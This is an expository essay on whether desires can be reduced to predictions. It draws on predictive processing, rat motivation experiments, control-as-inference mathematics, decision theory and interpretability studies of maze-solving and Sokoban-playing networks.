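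Van de Cruys and colleagues can say that the brain adjusts the precision of its predictions, so that a hunger striker's expectation of eating gets less weight than another expectation. That could describe what happens, but it doesn't explain why her brain weights the two expectations this way. The natural answer is that she cares more about her cause than about eating.

Any reduction of desires to something else renames them, so calling these expectations "desires renamed" isn't by itself an objection. The objection has force because calling desires predictions seems to imply that they are a kind of belief, while the states the theory needs have the features by which philosophers distinguish desires from beliefs. They resist the evidence, last until the world changes to match them, and get people to change it.

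### Preferences inside the model

Junker and colleagues think the two sides have been arguing about two different theories. In "optimistic" predictive processing, a creature predicts that things will go well for it, and acts to prevent prediction errors. In "preference" predictive processing, which developed from 2015 work by Friston and others, a creature compares several courses of action before acting. It estimates its situation, works out what each course would probably lead to, and chooses the one that best balances learning something with getting the outcomes it prefers.

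The creature's preference for those outcomes is called a prior preference, which is a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as a goal. It has the mathematical form of an expectation, but it doesn't represent what the creature thinks is happening. Suppose Ana's brain works this way, and she is nearly certain that her cupboards are empty, while her prior preferences make full cupboards highly probable. She considers staying at home, going to the shop, and phoning first to ask whether it is open. Going would probably fill the cupboards. Phoning wouldn't, but she would learn whether the trip was worth making. If she looks again and finds the cupboards bare, she becomes more certain that they are empty, but her preference for full ones doesn't change.

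Junker and colleagues conclude that a creature whose preferences appear as probabilities in the equations still has desires. It can believe it is in one situation while desiring to be in another, just as Humeans say. They think defenders of predictive processing must therefore choose between two versions of the theory. The optimistic version has only one kind of state, but it does not easily explain how creatures choose between actions and change their goals. The preference version explains more because it includes something that works like desire.

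Not everyone draws this conclusion. *Born to act* (2025) equates desire with prediction, on the grounds that evolution has given each kind of creature certain bodily states that it predicts and prefers to be in. But if a creature can prefer a state while estimating that it isn't in that state and probably won't reach it, "predict" means something different here from what it means in the theory of perception. A discussion of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) lists beliefs and preferences as separate parts of the theory's models.

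This weakens the support that predictive processing gives to Ratoff, whose view requires every state that moves people to act to be a belief based on evidence. In the optimistic version, some of these states resist evidence, and in the preference version, some were never estimates of the truth.

### Salt, hunger and the pull of a lever

Experiments on rats can test whether animals learn to want things as they learn what to expect. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that the brief appearance of a metal lever always meant an unpleasant taste of salt as strong as the Dead Sea's. The rats came to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then made the rats sodium-deficient for the first time and showed them the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always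 tasted disgusting to them. Several brain regions involved in motivation, including the nucleus accumbens, also became more active.

In many models of learning, an animal gradually estimates how good or bad a cue is, correcting the estimate each time the cue and its outcome occur together. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes this kind of estimate and proposes that the body's current state adjusts a cue's value from moment to moment. Every experience the rats had had of the lever was bad, so their learned estimate of it should have stayed bad until they tasted salt while deficient. Robinson and Berridge conclude that desires are more than the products of past learning. The rats used what they had learned about what the lever predicted, but they had not learned to want it.

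This is hard to reconcile with an account like Ratoff's, on which ends come from what one has pursued before, because these rats had previously avoided the lever. Ratoff could dismiss the case as a drive in an animal that doesn't reason, but people have bodily needs too. Friston would do better, because he could say that rats are born expecting a normal level of sodium, though he would have to add that they are also born expecting salt to restore it. Both expectations would then come from evolution, not from anything the rats had observed.

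Hunger gave a different result. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine (1992) trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then deprived some of the rats of food and tested them all with the lever no longer delivering any, so that they couldn't learn anything new about the food during the test. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had earlier eaten one of the foods while hungry adjusted their pressing to what the food was now worth to them.

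*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) reports a similar result with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports the same kind of learning in mice, based on a five-minute test without rewards that compared groups of 5 and 11 animals.

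Wanting does seem to depend on experience here, as belief does. Balleine's rats may have had to learn that the food was especially good when they were hungry. This fits Gregory's view, that desires respond to evidence about what is worth doing, better than it fits the view that desires are predictions. The rats already knew that pressing the lever brought food, and by eating it while hungry they learned how good it was, not how often they would press. A Humean can add that they learned this only because hunger, not a belief, had changed how the food tasted to them.

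A bodily need can immediately change how hard an animal works for a reward, as well as how it responds to cues. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), rats that lack sodium work harder for salt at once, even if they have never been deficient before. Salt may be a special case, and other needs may affect work for rewards only through experience. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, their dopamine neurons became less active. In sodium-deficient rats, the same neurons responded more strongly to the solution than to sugar. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) allows for both kinds of result, since in its account animals are born with some incentives but have to learn the value of others in a given bodily state.

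In both experiments, however, the rats' expectations about what the lever would bring stayed the same while their wanting changed. If wanting is a kind of prediction, it must be a prediction about something else, such as the state of the rat's own body. A sodium-deficient rat would have to keep predicting that it has enough sodium while signals from its body indicate that it doesn't, and act to make the prediction true instead of correcting it.

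## Can a goal be written as a probability, and what is lost?

Friston and his colleagues can replace rewards with prior beliefs because a goal can be written as a probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems to increase a number called reward, have a similar method called control as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes it as continuing earlier work on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system well. If this method could turn every problem of choice into a problem of inference without losing anything, it would support Ratoff's claim that deciding is a kind of predicting.

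### Supposing that one has already succeeded

An agent that wants as much reward as possible would normally ask which acts will earn the most. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how to replace that question with one about probability. We invent an event, "the behaviour was optimal", and suppose we have observed it. Then we infer what the agent probably did, as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom.

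The invented event means nothing until we say how probable it is. For a single step, Levine stipulates that:

P(O | *s*, *a*) = exp(*r*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the act, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, and O is the event that the step was optimal. exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. Since no probability can exceed 1, no reward can be above zero. This limit is harmless because we can subtract the highest possible reward from every reward without changing their order.

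Now let τ be a whole course of events, including every situation and every act, and let O be the event that every step was optimal. The standard rule for updating credences gives:

P(τ | O) ∝ P(τ) × exp(*R*(τ))

P(τ) is how probable the course of events was beforehand, *R*(τ) is the total reward it contains, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the agent knows exactly what each act will lead to, and every course of events is equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest reward becomes the most probable. Inferring what a successful agent did is then a good way to find out what to do.

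### Inferring good luck

The method goes wrong when the results depend on luck. Suppose Ana has to reach the shop before it closes. If she walks, she will get there wet, for a reward of −3. If she waits for a bus and it comes, she will get there dry, for a reward of 0. If it doesn't come, she will miss the shop, for a reward of −10. She thinks the bus has a 10 per cent chance of coming, so waiting has an average reward of −9, and she should walk. Suppose also that, before we take rewards into account, she is equally likely to walk or wait.

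| What happens | Probability beforehand | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability given O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana waits, bus comes | 5% | 0 | 1 | 66.7% |
| Ana waits, no bus | 45% | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.03% |
| Ana walks, bus comes | 5% | −3 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| Ana walks, no bus | 45% | −3 | 0.05 | 29.9% |

If we suppose that Ana did well, the probability that she waited is about 67 per cent, and the probability that the bus comes rises from 10 to 70 per cent. This is reasonable as an inference about the past, because if we learned that her trip had gone perfectly, we should conclude that she had probably caught the bus. But Ana hasn't learned anything about the bus, so if she acts on this inference, she is counting on luck.

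Levine calls the resulting estimates optimistic and warns that they lead agents to take risks. Under plain conditioning, the value of waiting is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), about −2.3, so one good outcome outweighs nine terrible ones. Scaling up the rewards makes this worse. If we double them all, Ana waits about 98 per cent of the time.

Levine fixes this by holding the agent's beliefs about the world constant. Supposing that Ana succeeds may change the probabilities of her own acts, but not the probability that the bus comes. Each act then gets a weight of exp(average reward), which is exp(−3) for walking and exp(−9) for waiting, so Ana walks with a probability of 99.75 per cent. She still waits occasionally because the method favours some randomness as well as high reward, and this randomness helps learning systems explore.

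Levine finds this remedy "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from ordinary inference, but then shows that it is a recognised kind of approximate inference. It finds the closest match to P(τ | O) that an agent can achieve by changing only its policy, the rule by which it chooses its acts. A cognitivist could therefore insist that Ana is still only inferring. But her evidence about buses gives her no reason to keep their probability fixed while she adjusts the probability of walking. She has to do so because she controls her legs but not the bus. The plain version failed even though it had separate terms for probability and reward, because supposing success changed both her acts and her expectations. The method works once her goal no longer affects what she believes about the world.

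The assumption of success isn't a belief either, since Clark's definition of belief excludes assumptions made for the sake of argument. Ana assumes she does well in order to work out how. If she walks and finds the shop closed, she wasn't wrong to assume success.

### The same mistake in trained systems and at lunch

Some trained systems make the mistake that Ana avoids. A Decision Transformer learns from records of past behaviour to predict which act an agent took, given its situation and the total reward that followed. An operator then specifies a high total and carries out the act the system predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave such a system a choice between a safe act that always earned 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles sometimes earned 1 but lost 2.5 on average. This gamble produced a third of the records that ended with a reward of exactly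 1, so a system that copied those records would choose it a third of the time and average −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the records of success leave out the times when the gamble failed.

In an experiment by Paster and colleagues, the system averaged −0.02 at best. They then grouped the records by what the agent had done, leaving luck aside, and trained a second system to aim for a high average within a group. The second system earned the full 1. It also did better at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and at the puzzle game 2048. They proved that, even with unlimited data, systems of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that the goal was achieved would give no information about luck.

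Ratoff's theory has a similar problem, because Tom reasons backwards from having eaten a burrito to its most likely cause. Suppose that nine times out of ten he goes to a truck that has burritos on half of all days, and otherwise he goes to one that always has them. If he eats a burrito, it probably came from the unreliable truck, with odds of 45 to 10. On this theory, he should therefore predict that he will go to that truck, even though he would be certain to get a burrito at the other one. Ratoff could reply that people have a record of choosing reliable means, but Tom's record is of usually choosing the unreliable truck.

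### Preferences among the predictions

Active inference writes the goal in a different place. In the version that compares courses of action before acting, an agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, G. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, divide it into two parts, which we can write as:

G(π) = −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[D(*q*(*s* | *o*, π), *q*(*s* | π))]

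Here *o* is what the agent will observe, *s* is the situation it will be in, and E is the average over *q*, the agent's actual expectations under the plan. The prior preference, *p̃*, gives high probability to observations the agent wants, and the tilde marks it as biased. The first term is therefore the average surprise the plan would bring if the agent expected to get what it wanted. In the second term, D measures how far an observation would change the agent's beliefs about its situation, so plans that bring useful information score better.

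We can turn Ana's rewards into prior preferences by making the probability of each outcome proportional to exp(reward). Arriving dry gets 95 per cent, arriving wet nearly 5 per cent, and missing the shop almost nothing. The first term is then 3.05 for walking and 9.05 for waiting. If Ana would learn whether the bus is running by waiting but not by walking, the information reduces the total for waiting to 8.72, which is still higher than the total for walking, so she walks.

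She avoids false optimism because she uses *q* to predict whether the bus will come and *p̃* only to judge the result. If *p̃* were her forecast, she should be willing to bet at odds of nearly 20 to 1 that she will arrive dry, and she would lose most of those bets.

According to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the goal from outside, while active inference builds the goal into the model. They think active inference loses a "degree of freedom" because a distribution that represents the observations an agent wants can't also represent the ones it is likely to get. In return, active inference gains the information term, which makes an agent explore where it has something to learn. Under control as inference, an agent only explores at random. When they moved the goal in active inference from the prior to the part of the model that links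 situations to observations, they recovered the formula of control as inference for agents that can see their situation directly.

Active inference and control as inference are close enough that *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), active inference encodes goals in priors, while control as inference encodes them through conditioning. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) needs no explicit reward function, but its model still has one term for how situations produce observations and another for the observations the agent prefers.

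### Are a prior and a utility function interchangeable?

A utility function gives each outcome a number that says how much an agent values it. The conversion we used for Ana works for utilities in general:

*p̃*(*o*) = exp(U(*o*)) / Z

U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms recovers the utilities, apart from the constant ln Z, which is the same for every outcome and so doesn't affect any choice. If we ignore the information term, an agent that maximises average utility and one that minimises expected free energy will rank all plans the same way.

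But the conversion is not always possible. If utility rises in proportion to the amount of money one has, and there is no limit to that amount, the values of exp(U) have no finite total, so dividing them by a constant Z cannot turn them into probabilities.

The information term makes a bigger difference. If Ana were maximising average reward, dividing all her utilities by 20 wouldn't change her choice, and she would still walk. Under active inference, the smaller utilities produce a flatter prior preference. Learning about the bus then outweighs the difference between the outcomes, so she waits. A prior preference therefore also fixes how much an agent cares about its goals compared with learning, which an ordinary utility function leaves open.

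With these exceptions, a prior and a utility function can express the same goal, but that doesn't make the goal a belief. If we recorded how much Ana likes each dish on a menu as percentages that add up to 100, they still wouldn't be forecasts of what the waiter will bring.

### Trading credences for stakes

Even if a goal can be written as a probability, an observer might hope to tell from people's choices which of their probabilities are beliefs. Suppose Mia and Noor are packing for a walk, and each has room for either an umbrella or sunglasses. Mia's credence is 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in sun, but bright light gives her headaches, so having the right item matters four times as much to her in the sun. Noor thinks rain and sun are equally likely and cares equally about having the right item in either.

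For Mia, the umbrella is worth 0.8 × 1 and the sunglasses are worth 0.2 × 4, which are both 0.8. She is indifferent between them, and so is Noor. If dark clouds appear, which both consider three times as likely before rain as before sun, Mia's credence in rain rises to 92 per cent and Noor's to 75 per cent. Mia's umbrella is then worth 0.92 and her sunglasses about 0.31, so she values the umbrella three times as much as the sunglasses, and so does Noor. The clouds triple the weight of rain relative to sun for both women, so they go on choosing alike.

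Suppose Mia thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of sun, and an observer lets her choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if it's sunny. She will bet on rain if money is worth the same to her in any weather. But if it is worth four times as much to her in the sun, she will be indifferent between the bets, as would someone who thinks rain and sun are equally likely and values money the same in both. Leonard Savage proved that preferences that satisfy certain rules determine a person's credences uniquely. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this result implicitly assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't vary with the state of the world.

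Without that assumption, we can change a person's credences without changing their choices, by adjusting their utilities to match. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replaces the person's credence *p*(*s*) in each state *s* with a different credence *c*(*s*), and multiplies the utility of everything in that state by *p*(*s*)/*c*(*s*). When we multiply credence by utility, *c*(*s*) cancels, so the product is the same as before. The new credences can reverse which of two states is more probable, as long as they don't give zero probability to anything the person thought possible.

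Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, says that in standard models only the products of probability and utility matter to decisions. Economists have tried to separate probability from utility by also considering people's actions and observations. For example, if Mia could make sun more likely, she might pay to do so, while Noor wouldn't. But to learn anything from this, the observer would have to know how much influence Mia thinks she has, which is another of her beliefs.

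### Jeffrey and Bolker's looser theory

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument about desire and belief, even the utility of a given outcome doesn't stay fixed. Jeffrey assigns both probability and utility to propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends". In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) states when preferences among propositions can be represented this way and how far they determine the probabilities and utilities.

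Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the rule for changing the numbers in a convenient form. Set the utility of something certain to zero. Then we can replace every probability P and utility U with:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + *c*U(A))

U′(A) = *a*U(A) / (1 + *c*U(A))

The number *a* must be positive, and *c* can be any number that keeps 1 + *c*U(A) above zero for every proposition. The first line makes the new probability depend on utility. Suppose Leo thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a job, and the utility of getting it is 1 and of not getting it −1. With *a* = 1 and *c* = ½, the chance of getting the job becomes 75 per cent, its utility falls to 2/3, and the utility of not getting it falls to −2. The same preferences therefore fit both the original numbers and the new ones, on which Leo is more hopeful about the job but would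 be hurt more by a rejection.

Evidence doesn't distinguish the two sets of numbers. If Leo learns that the firm has rung his referees, he will compare propositions such as "they rang my referees and I get the job", and those propositions were already ranked in the same order under both sets.

Broome explains that Savage's theory determines probabilities and utilities more tightly because it uses more preferences. These include preferences among gambles such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin can control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, so more combinations of probability and utility fit their preferences. The exception is someone whose utilities have no upper or lower limit. Any *c* other than zero would give some proposition a negative probability, so her preferences fix her credences. Broome thinks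 it unclear what is special about such preferences.

### Wanting food, or wanting to starve

The observer must also account for people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine built to infer a person's values from her behavior. They divide the person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes all her false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. They also give the machine a complete description of what she would do in every situation, so watching her would add no information.

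Even then, any reward function fits Ana's behavior if we pair it with the right planner. When she goes shopping, she may want food and plan sensibly. She may want to starve and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or she may value nothing and have a planner that sends her to the shop regardless of what she values.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't help here. A program can turn the sensible Ana into the perverse one by reversing two signs, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The description in which Ana values nothing is even simpler. A realistic account of her would be more complex, because it would have to include details such as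 exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less.

The simplicity part of their argument is less secure than the rest. It depends on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody knows how to define, and they only conjecture, with informal support, that realistic accounts of people are never among the simplest. But the point about reversed signs needs little more than a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

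People manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Asking Ana what she wants wouldn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is also behavior, and a perverse planner could produce a misleading answer.

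### Different states behind the same conduct

Some philosophers would say that if no choice could distinguish Mia from Noor, there is no difference between them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls these philosophers constructivists. They regard credences and utilities as a convenient way to describe preferences, so any numbers that yield the same preferences are equally good. Realists think credences exist in their own right and help cause preferences.

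A realist doesn't have to treat every difference in the numbers as real. The philosopher Zynda pointed out that we could replace each credence *p* with 9*p* + 1, change the formula for expected utility to match, and predict the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as a change of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It doesn't treat the trade between credences and stakes this way. Mia thinks rain is more likely than sun and Noor doesn't, and changing the scale wouldn't remove that disagreement.

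By this standard, converting a utility function into a prior preference looks like a change of notation that leaves the agent's goal as it was, at least where the information term plays no part. We can't infer that goals are beliefs from the fact that priors can reproduce any behaviour, because a new notation isn't a discovery about the state it describes. A Humean can't rely on behaviour either, since the same choices also fit an agent whose utilities we have partly rewritten as probabilities.

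States of mind also differ in what changes them. If a doctor cures Mia's headaches, sunglasses will matter less to her and she will pack the umbrella, but she will be no more confident of rain. A better weather forecast would change how confident she is of rain, but not her dislike of bright light. A constructivist can reply that these are just further facts about her conduct, which we interpret by assuming that doctors change what people care about and forecasters change what they expect. That is true, but the assumption could be right or wrong about what happens inside her.

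Her brain might contain one quantity that changes with the clouds and another that changes with the headaches. Or it might store only their product, the weight she gives to each kind of weather. She could still make the same choices, but no part of what she stored would be her belief about the rain. We can't tell from her choices alone which of these is true, though investigators who can look inside a system, as they can with a trained network, have more evidence.

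## Where do trained AI systems hold their goals?

Investigators can read every number in a trained neural network, whereas nobody can read off what a person's brain stores. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the network does its task well. When the network receives an input, each unit takes on a value called an activation. Investigators can record the activations, change some of them and run the network again to see what difference it makes. But they still need to know where a goal might be and how to tell it from a belief.

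### Where a goal could be

The reward used to train an AI system can be separate from the goals the trained system holds. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to solve mazes. During training, the software recorded a reward of +10 whenever the network reached a piece of cheese. But the network received only a picture of the maze, and the reward played no part in what it did after training. The reward also did not determine which goal the network would acquire. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway.

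Many systems also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come, and some make whichever move has the highest estimate. These estimates behave like beliefs, since training corrects them when the reward turns out higher or lower. Such a system somewhat resembles Gregory's view of people, on which desires are beliefs about what they have reason to do. But the estimates lead to sensible moves only because the system follows a rule of picking the highest one, and that rule isn't an estimate of anything. A system that picked the lowest would make bad moves from the same estimates.

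People can also give a system its goal as an input, for example by telling a robot to fetch coffee or a language model (a network trained to continue text) to summarise a report.

A Decision Transformer takes a total reward as one of its inputs. In the records the system learned from, this total described how things had gone, but when an operator specifies a high one, it is a demand. The network makes the same sort of prediction in both cases, so whether the number describes an outcome or sets a target depends on what people do with the prediction.

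Finally, a system may have a goal that no particular part of it holds. A robot that always turns towards its brighter side will end up at a lamp, though nothing in it represents being there. Reaching the lamp can still count as its goal, because its behaviour is directed at that outcome. But then the robot has no inner state that a cognitivist could call a belief.

### Representing an intention without having it

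An investigator could easily mistake a language model's representation of a user's intention for an intention of the model's own. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), based on experiments with six models, concludes that models represent what a user means more reliably than they act on it. Such a representation is more like a belief than an intention, because it is about someone else. Ana's neighbour can know that Ana intends to go shopping without intending to go too.

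Researchers usually find such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a feature off a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the feature. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe may also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and seeing whether the probe learns those too. They can test whether the network uses the feature by removing it from the activations and measuring how much the network's performance changes.

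Similar doubts arise about plans. A language model writes a poem a word or so at a time. Suppose its first line ends in "night", and investigators can read the word "light" from its activations before it starts the second line. The model may already have chosen "light" and be picking the earlier words to lead up to it. Or the activations may just hold information that helps the model choose the next word and also happens to indicate how the line will end.

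*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) draws this distinction when discussing how models anticipate events in stories. Following Hanna and Ameisen, it says that a stronger case for planning requires an intervention that affects both the later target and the text that prepares for it. If investigators replace the target "light" with "bright", the line should end in "bright", and the words before it should change to fit. It also reports that in Ma and Rui's 2026 rhyme experiments, the effects varied with the model and with where in the text they intervened. Evidence that one model plans its rhymes therefore may not apply to another.

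Even if the experiment fully succeeded, it would show that the model plans but not whether its plan is a prediction, so cognitivists and their opponents could still disagree. A word that the model has settled on, and that shapes the words before it, seems to play both of Bratman's roles for intention, controlling conduct and prompting planning. But Ratoff could reply that the model has predicted how the line will end and is inferring what probably comes before, just as Tom infers the walk to the food truck from the burrito.

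### Which one changes?

Direction of fit suggests a way to tell a goal from a belief. Investigators can create a mismatch between a representation and the world, then see whether the system revises the representation, as it would a belief, or acts to change the world, as it would for a goal. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) draws a similar distinction, describing desires, unlike cognitive states, as "driven, rather than eroded, by prediction error".

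Suppose an agent in a maze heads from the bottom left towards the top right. It may represent "the cheese is at top right" and be looking for cheese, or it may represent "I will be at top right". To test for the first, an experimenter can put the cheese at the bottom right, in plain view. If the agent is looking for cheese, its representation of where the cheese is should change, and it should change course.

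The experimenter can test the second by blocking the usual path to the corner and leaving a longer one open. If "I will be at top right" was just a forecast based on the usual path, the agent should become less confident of it. If it was a goal, the agent should keep it and take the longer path.

This test can mistake a belief for a goal if the belief persists despite contrary evidence. For example, an agent that has only ever found cheese in the corner might be slow to register cheese anywhere else. The test can also miss a goal, because goals respond to some evidence too. Ana would give up her trip if she heard that the shop had burned down. Similarly, an agent that stops when every path is blocked may still have had the goal of reaching the corner. The test is most informative when the representation is false but the agent could still make it true.

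Changing an agent's behavior by editing an internal representation doesn't show whether that representation is a belief or a goal. A cheese-seeking agent will go to the bottom right if investigators make it register cheese there, but also if they give it the goal of being there. To tell these apart, they would need to change how the agent responds to cheese. If it avoided cheese, the belief that there was cheese at the bottom right would keep it away, while the goal of being there would still send it there.

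### Steering the maze network

Mini and colleagues collected more than 5,000 runs of the maze network through mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of runs. Using three distances, such as the number of steps from the split to the cheese, they could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would do so. The network was generally more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

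They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activations where the cheese was. The experimenters replaced these activations with ones recorded in other mazes. When the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with only 11 per cent when the cheese had been in the same place.

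They could also steer the network by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the network's usual route. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

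Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the channels change when an experimenter moves the cheese, as a belief about its location should. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They calculated how the presence of cheese changed the activations in a maze, and subtracted that difference while the network was running. In many mazes, the network then behaved as if someone had hidden the cheese. A hungry man who can't see the food on the table still wants to eat, but he doesn't know the food is there. If the network's case is similar, the edits gave it false information about where the cheese was but left its attraction to cheese intact. That attraction would then lie in how later layers use the information.

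The channels also help to explain why the network goes to the corner. In the examples that Mini and colleagues display, the channels show the cheese where it really is. If the network went to the corner because it represented the cheese as being there, the channels should have shown the cheese there. So unless some other part of the network holds a mistaken belief, the network goes to the corner for some reason other than expecting to find cheese.

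It doesn't follow that the network represents "I will be at top right". Mini and colleagues altered mazes so that a path led further into the corner, and calculated how this changed the activations. Adding that difference to the activations in the original mazes made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. They suggest that the addition raises the priority of reaching the corner, which would make the added activations part of a goal. But the addition might instead make the network register a path that isn't there. The tendency to go up and to the right might also be spread across the weights, with no activation representing the corner as a destination.

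### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody built a model of the game or a planning procedure into the network. The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

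The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted these much more accurately from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these paths from both ends at once, and sometimes replaced a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as they should if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

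The researchers then designed puzzles that the player could solve by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the player took the short route. The researchers changed the activations so that the network represented the player as never using the short route and as starting on the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| What the edit rerouted | Success with the edit, by layer | Success with random edits of similar size, by layer |
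|---|---|---|
| The player | 95%, 90%, 99% | 34%, 30%, 28% |
| A box | 56%, 73%, 81% | 32%, 31%, 4% |

These results are much stronger evidence of planning than successful probes would be, because the representations affect what the player does, and editing part of a route seems to make the network compute the rest.

The result fits both Ratoff's view and Bratman's. The researchers found these states by looking for information about what the player would do, and the states help to make the player do it. On both views, an intention carries such information and helps cause the action. The network also replaces blocked paths, but this doesn't decide between the views, because a blocked path is a reason to revise both forecasts and plans.

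An experimenter could test whether the network's states are forecasts or plans by taking over the controls at a predictable point and walking the player along a fixed route. If the states are forecasts, they should come to include the forced steps, just as Ana expects to get wet on Wednesday without intending to. If they are plans, they should include only the steps the network chooses.

The experiment also doesn't show where the network holds its goal. The edits changed how the player got the boxes onto the targets, but in every successful trial it still got them there. If the network has a state that represents having all the boxes on their targets as its goal, the edits didn't change it.

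### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

Observers can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by watching its choices alone, but they can infer more about its beliefs if they choose the goals themselves. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent that receives goals as input can achieve a wide enough range of them, someone who gives it goals and sees only its choices can work out what it must have learned about the world.

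Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, and an investigator wants to know how often a push opens it. She can find out from the robot's choices, without asking it for a probability or looking inside it. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can start by turning left, after which the door must open on at most three of ten pushes, or by turning right, after which the door must open on more than three. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely to succeed. She then repeats the test with four instead of three, then five, and so on. If the robot turns right when the number is three but left when it is four, its choices imply that about 40 per cent of pushes open the door.

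The theorem says how accurate such estimates must be. Let P be the true probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and P̂ the investigator's estimate. Let *n* be the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

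If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth when *n* is 101, and within 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. So an agent can't become good at long tasks without learning how the world works. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only need to achieve immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may contain no information about these probabilities, even if every choice is the best possible.

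In a small test with 20 situations and five actions, their method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their situation. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

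This result comes closer to separating belief from goal than the experiments on planning. The same information about the door serves whichever goal the investigator sets, and it concerns what a push would do, not whether the robot will push. That division fits the Humean view well. But the investigator gave the robot its goals, so the theorem doesn't tell us where a system would keep a goal that nobody gave it. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

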